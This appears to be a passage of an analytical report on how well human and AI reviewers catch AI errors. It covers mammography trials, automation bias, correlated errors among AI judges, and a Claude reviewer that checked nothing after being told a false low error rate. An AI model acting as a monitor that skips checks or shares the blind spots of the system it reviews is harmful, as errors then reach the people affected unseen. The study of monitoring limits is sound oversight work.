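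The saving came from dropping most second readings. The trial didn't measure reading time, so it doesn't show that AI made each reading faster. If a reading takes one minute of a radiologist's time at $150 an hour, avoiding 48,444 readings saved about $121,000, or $2.28 per woman screened with AI. A hospital would save money on reading alone only if the software cost less than $2.28 per woman, although finding cancers earlier may also save on treatment.

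At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial is not evidence that AI can screen alone. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to providing that evidence. AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a 95% range of 0.93 to 1.04, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. But scans above the AI's risk threshold went to a consensus conference, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, so people still helped make the final decision on those scans.

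Leaving low-risk cases unread can look safer than it is when an AI system is tested only against past human decisions. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested an AI system on a sample with extra cancer cases. The 22% of scans that the AI scored lowest contained only three of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but 23 of the 305 that appeared later. Some of those 23 may not have been visible at screening. The radiologists and the AI may both have missed others, which a test based only on what radiologists found would leave out.

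### People who defer to the AI

Faster checks save less than they seem to if reviewers accept the AI's wrong suggestions. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier gave AI too little weight, but other studies have found the opposite. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which people read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Accuracy was about 80% when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced readers.

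Experience gave stronger protection in two other experiments. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested only nine readers. When the AI gave false findings, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while very experienced readers' ratings did not change. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that misleading AI estimates nearly halved accuracy on malignant cases among radiologists early in their training, but not among advanced trainees.

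AI can raise reviewers' average accuracy while making them worse at catching its errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong. On those figures, the feedback raises average accuracy if the AI is right more than 26% of the time. But a firm that employs reviewers to catch the AI's errors needs to know how much accuracy falls when the AI is wrong.

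If reviewers defer to the AI and the detection rate of the faster checks falls from 80% to 45%, those checks cost less overall than unaided ones only when a missed error costs less than $184. Having people check the riskiest tenth of cases without seeing the AI's verdict would be better than these faster checks whatever a missed error costs, because it costs less to run and catches 64% of errors.

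The simplest way to keep reviewers from deferring to the AI is to have them judge the case before they see its answer. In the Swedish trial, radiologists saw the risk score from the start, but the software hid its marks on the image until they had finished their own reading. They recalled only 38.9% of the women whose scans it rated as extra-high risk, although their instructions were to recall all but the obvious false alarms. This shows that they didn't simply follow its warnings, but it doesn't show whether a low score made them less careful. The researchers wanted low scores to make radiologists less suspicious, so that there would be fewer false alarms.

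In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists did their initial readings without seeing the AI's results, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. The two radiologists at the consensus conference could then see the AI's results, according to Hernström and colleagues. Independent initial readings preserve the value of a second opinion but save no reading time unless the AI replaces a radiologist.

Warnings are less reliable. The same review of imaging tools reports that clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable. A firm can measure this problem directly. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the person's first decision, the AI's answer and the final decision, then counting how often a right first decision became a wrong final one.

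### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

If an AI system errs in 2% of cases and an independent reviewer misses 20% of those errors, 0.4% of decisions are errors that get through. If the reviewer shares the system's blind spots and misses 70%, 1.4% get through. Over a million decisions, at $50 per error, the difference is $500,000. Adding a second independent reviewer would cut the 0.4% to 0.08%, but one with the same blind spots as the first would catch almost none of the remaining errors.

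Catalini and colleagues warn that, for this reason, using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence." *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions, suggests that the problem is real. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

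In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of the agreement could come from badly worded questions or mistakes in the answer key, which would make good models appear to share the same error.

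Another way to measure shared errors is to calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent.

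Studies of other tasks found similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 set-ups for labelling products were equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

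The studies disagree about whether using models from different companies helps. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the panel beat each individual judge. Kohli found almost no such difference between families, and the best individual judge roughly matched or beat the panel. Several of the models in these tests are old, but Kim and colleagues' finding gives little reason to expect better models to be more independent.

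When two models' errors are correlated, the reviewing model's overall accuracy overstates how many of the other's errors it will catch. If each model gives the wrong yes-or-no verdict in 20% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the second model is wrong in 51% of the cases that the first got wrong.

### A second model as reviewer

AI reviewers can do little better than chance at judging code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten current models judge 2,180 pieces of finished code, half of them wrong. The models were right 53% of the time. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and three strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The test was hard because the wrong code came from AI agents that had submitted it as finished, but a reviewer has to catch such errors.

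A strict reviewer would be expensive at ordinary error rates. If 200 of 10,000 changes are wrong and the reviewer rejects half of the correct ones, it produces 4,900 false alarms. These cost less if they go back to an AI agent instead of a person. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct code at random, the code still worked about 98% of the time after the agents tried to repair it.

Using a different model for review seems to help if that model is good. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that had written the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a strong model from another company found 56.7%. At a 2% error rate, using the mixed pair would reduce the rate of missed errors from 1.15% to 0.87%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the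 other company's model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from the difference between the models. A weaker outside model did no better than the original one.

Finding more errors also may not improve accuracy if the reviewer raises too many false alarms. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own answers flagged the most errors but rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not significantly improve. A reviewer from another model family flagged fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

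### "Counting the Bandages"

Lijo's title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who tried shaving with two razors at once. He saved 44 seconds but lost two minutes bandaging his throat. The paper's experiment tests whether AI reviewers make a similar mistake. An AI system wrote short briefs containing nine financial figures from company filings, and some drafts had one planted error. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up any figure. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average when the chance that a draft contained an error was above 4.5% (27 minutes out of 600).

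In 96% of 120 reviews, the reviewer checked either nothing or all nine figures. It checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews when the stated error rate was 2%, and everything in all reviews when the rate was 10% or higher. Partial checking would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, but the reviewer almost never tried it.

This makes AI reviewers very sensitive to what they are told about the system they check. Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true rate was 30%. In 29 of 40 reviews it looked up nothing, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The false error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the errors that escaped added 135 minutes. Telling the reviewer to treat the rate as unverified didn't help, because in many reviews it called the rate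 unverified and then checked nothing. A firm would do better to withhold such claims and require a fixed number of lookups.

Another test compared two ways of producing a correct brief. Either Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model, wrote a draft that Sonnet reviewed, or Sonnet wrote the brief alone. Haiku with review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long, and no errors escaped under either arrangement. The reviewer had nothing to find because Haiku made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. Review might still be useful with a worse drafter, but the test shows that the cost of review can outweigh the savings from using a cheaper model.

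A firm could have discovered that this review was unnecessary with about 67 audits. If all were error-free, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that the error rate was below 4.5%, the level at which full checking pays for itself.

### When an AI reviewer can work alone

An AI reviewer is most reliable when it can easily look up the right answer. Lijo's reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure 20 times, and corrected the figure every time. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers had only the code and their own judgment, and did little better than chance. In the same study, AI agents had to complete 20 coding requests in a row. Sending them one outside message after each failure, stating only that verification had failed, raised the share of sequences they completed from 51% to 59%. Naming the failed test helped more. A firm should therefore spend on tests, records and other sources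 of correct answers before it pays for more AI opinions.

The firm also has to be able to reverse the errors that get through. In the earlier software example, 6% of changes fail, and a failure costs $700 with staged release and rollback but $60,600 without them. If an AI reviewer misses 70% of the faults, the expected loss per change is $29 with these safeguards and $2,545 without them, so an hour of a senior engineer's time is easy to justify only when the firm lacks them.

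A reviewer model from another company may still miss the same errors as the firm's own system, so the firm has to measure what share of that system's errors the reviewer misses. A comparison with human reviewers, such as Meta's, doesn't measure this. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the best test uses errors that people have found in audits. With 200 of them, the firm can estimate the miss rate to within about seven percentage points. At a 2% error rate, finding 200 takes at least 10,000 human checks, which cost $20,000 at $2.00 each, though a firm with old review records may already have enough errors.

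People also have to keep auditing decisions that the AI reviewer has approved, because when it makes the same mistake as the AI it checks, there is no disagreement to investigate. Auditing a random sample of 1,000 approved decisions costs $2,000. Human reviewers who catch 80% of errors will find about three in that sample if 0.4% of approved decisions are wrong, and about 11 if 1.4% are.

AI can reduce the cost of that audit only so far. Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that if an AI judge is no more capable than the system it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. An audit that takes 3,000 human checks without AI would still take at least 1,500 with such a judge.
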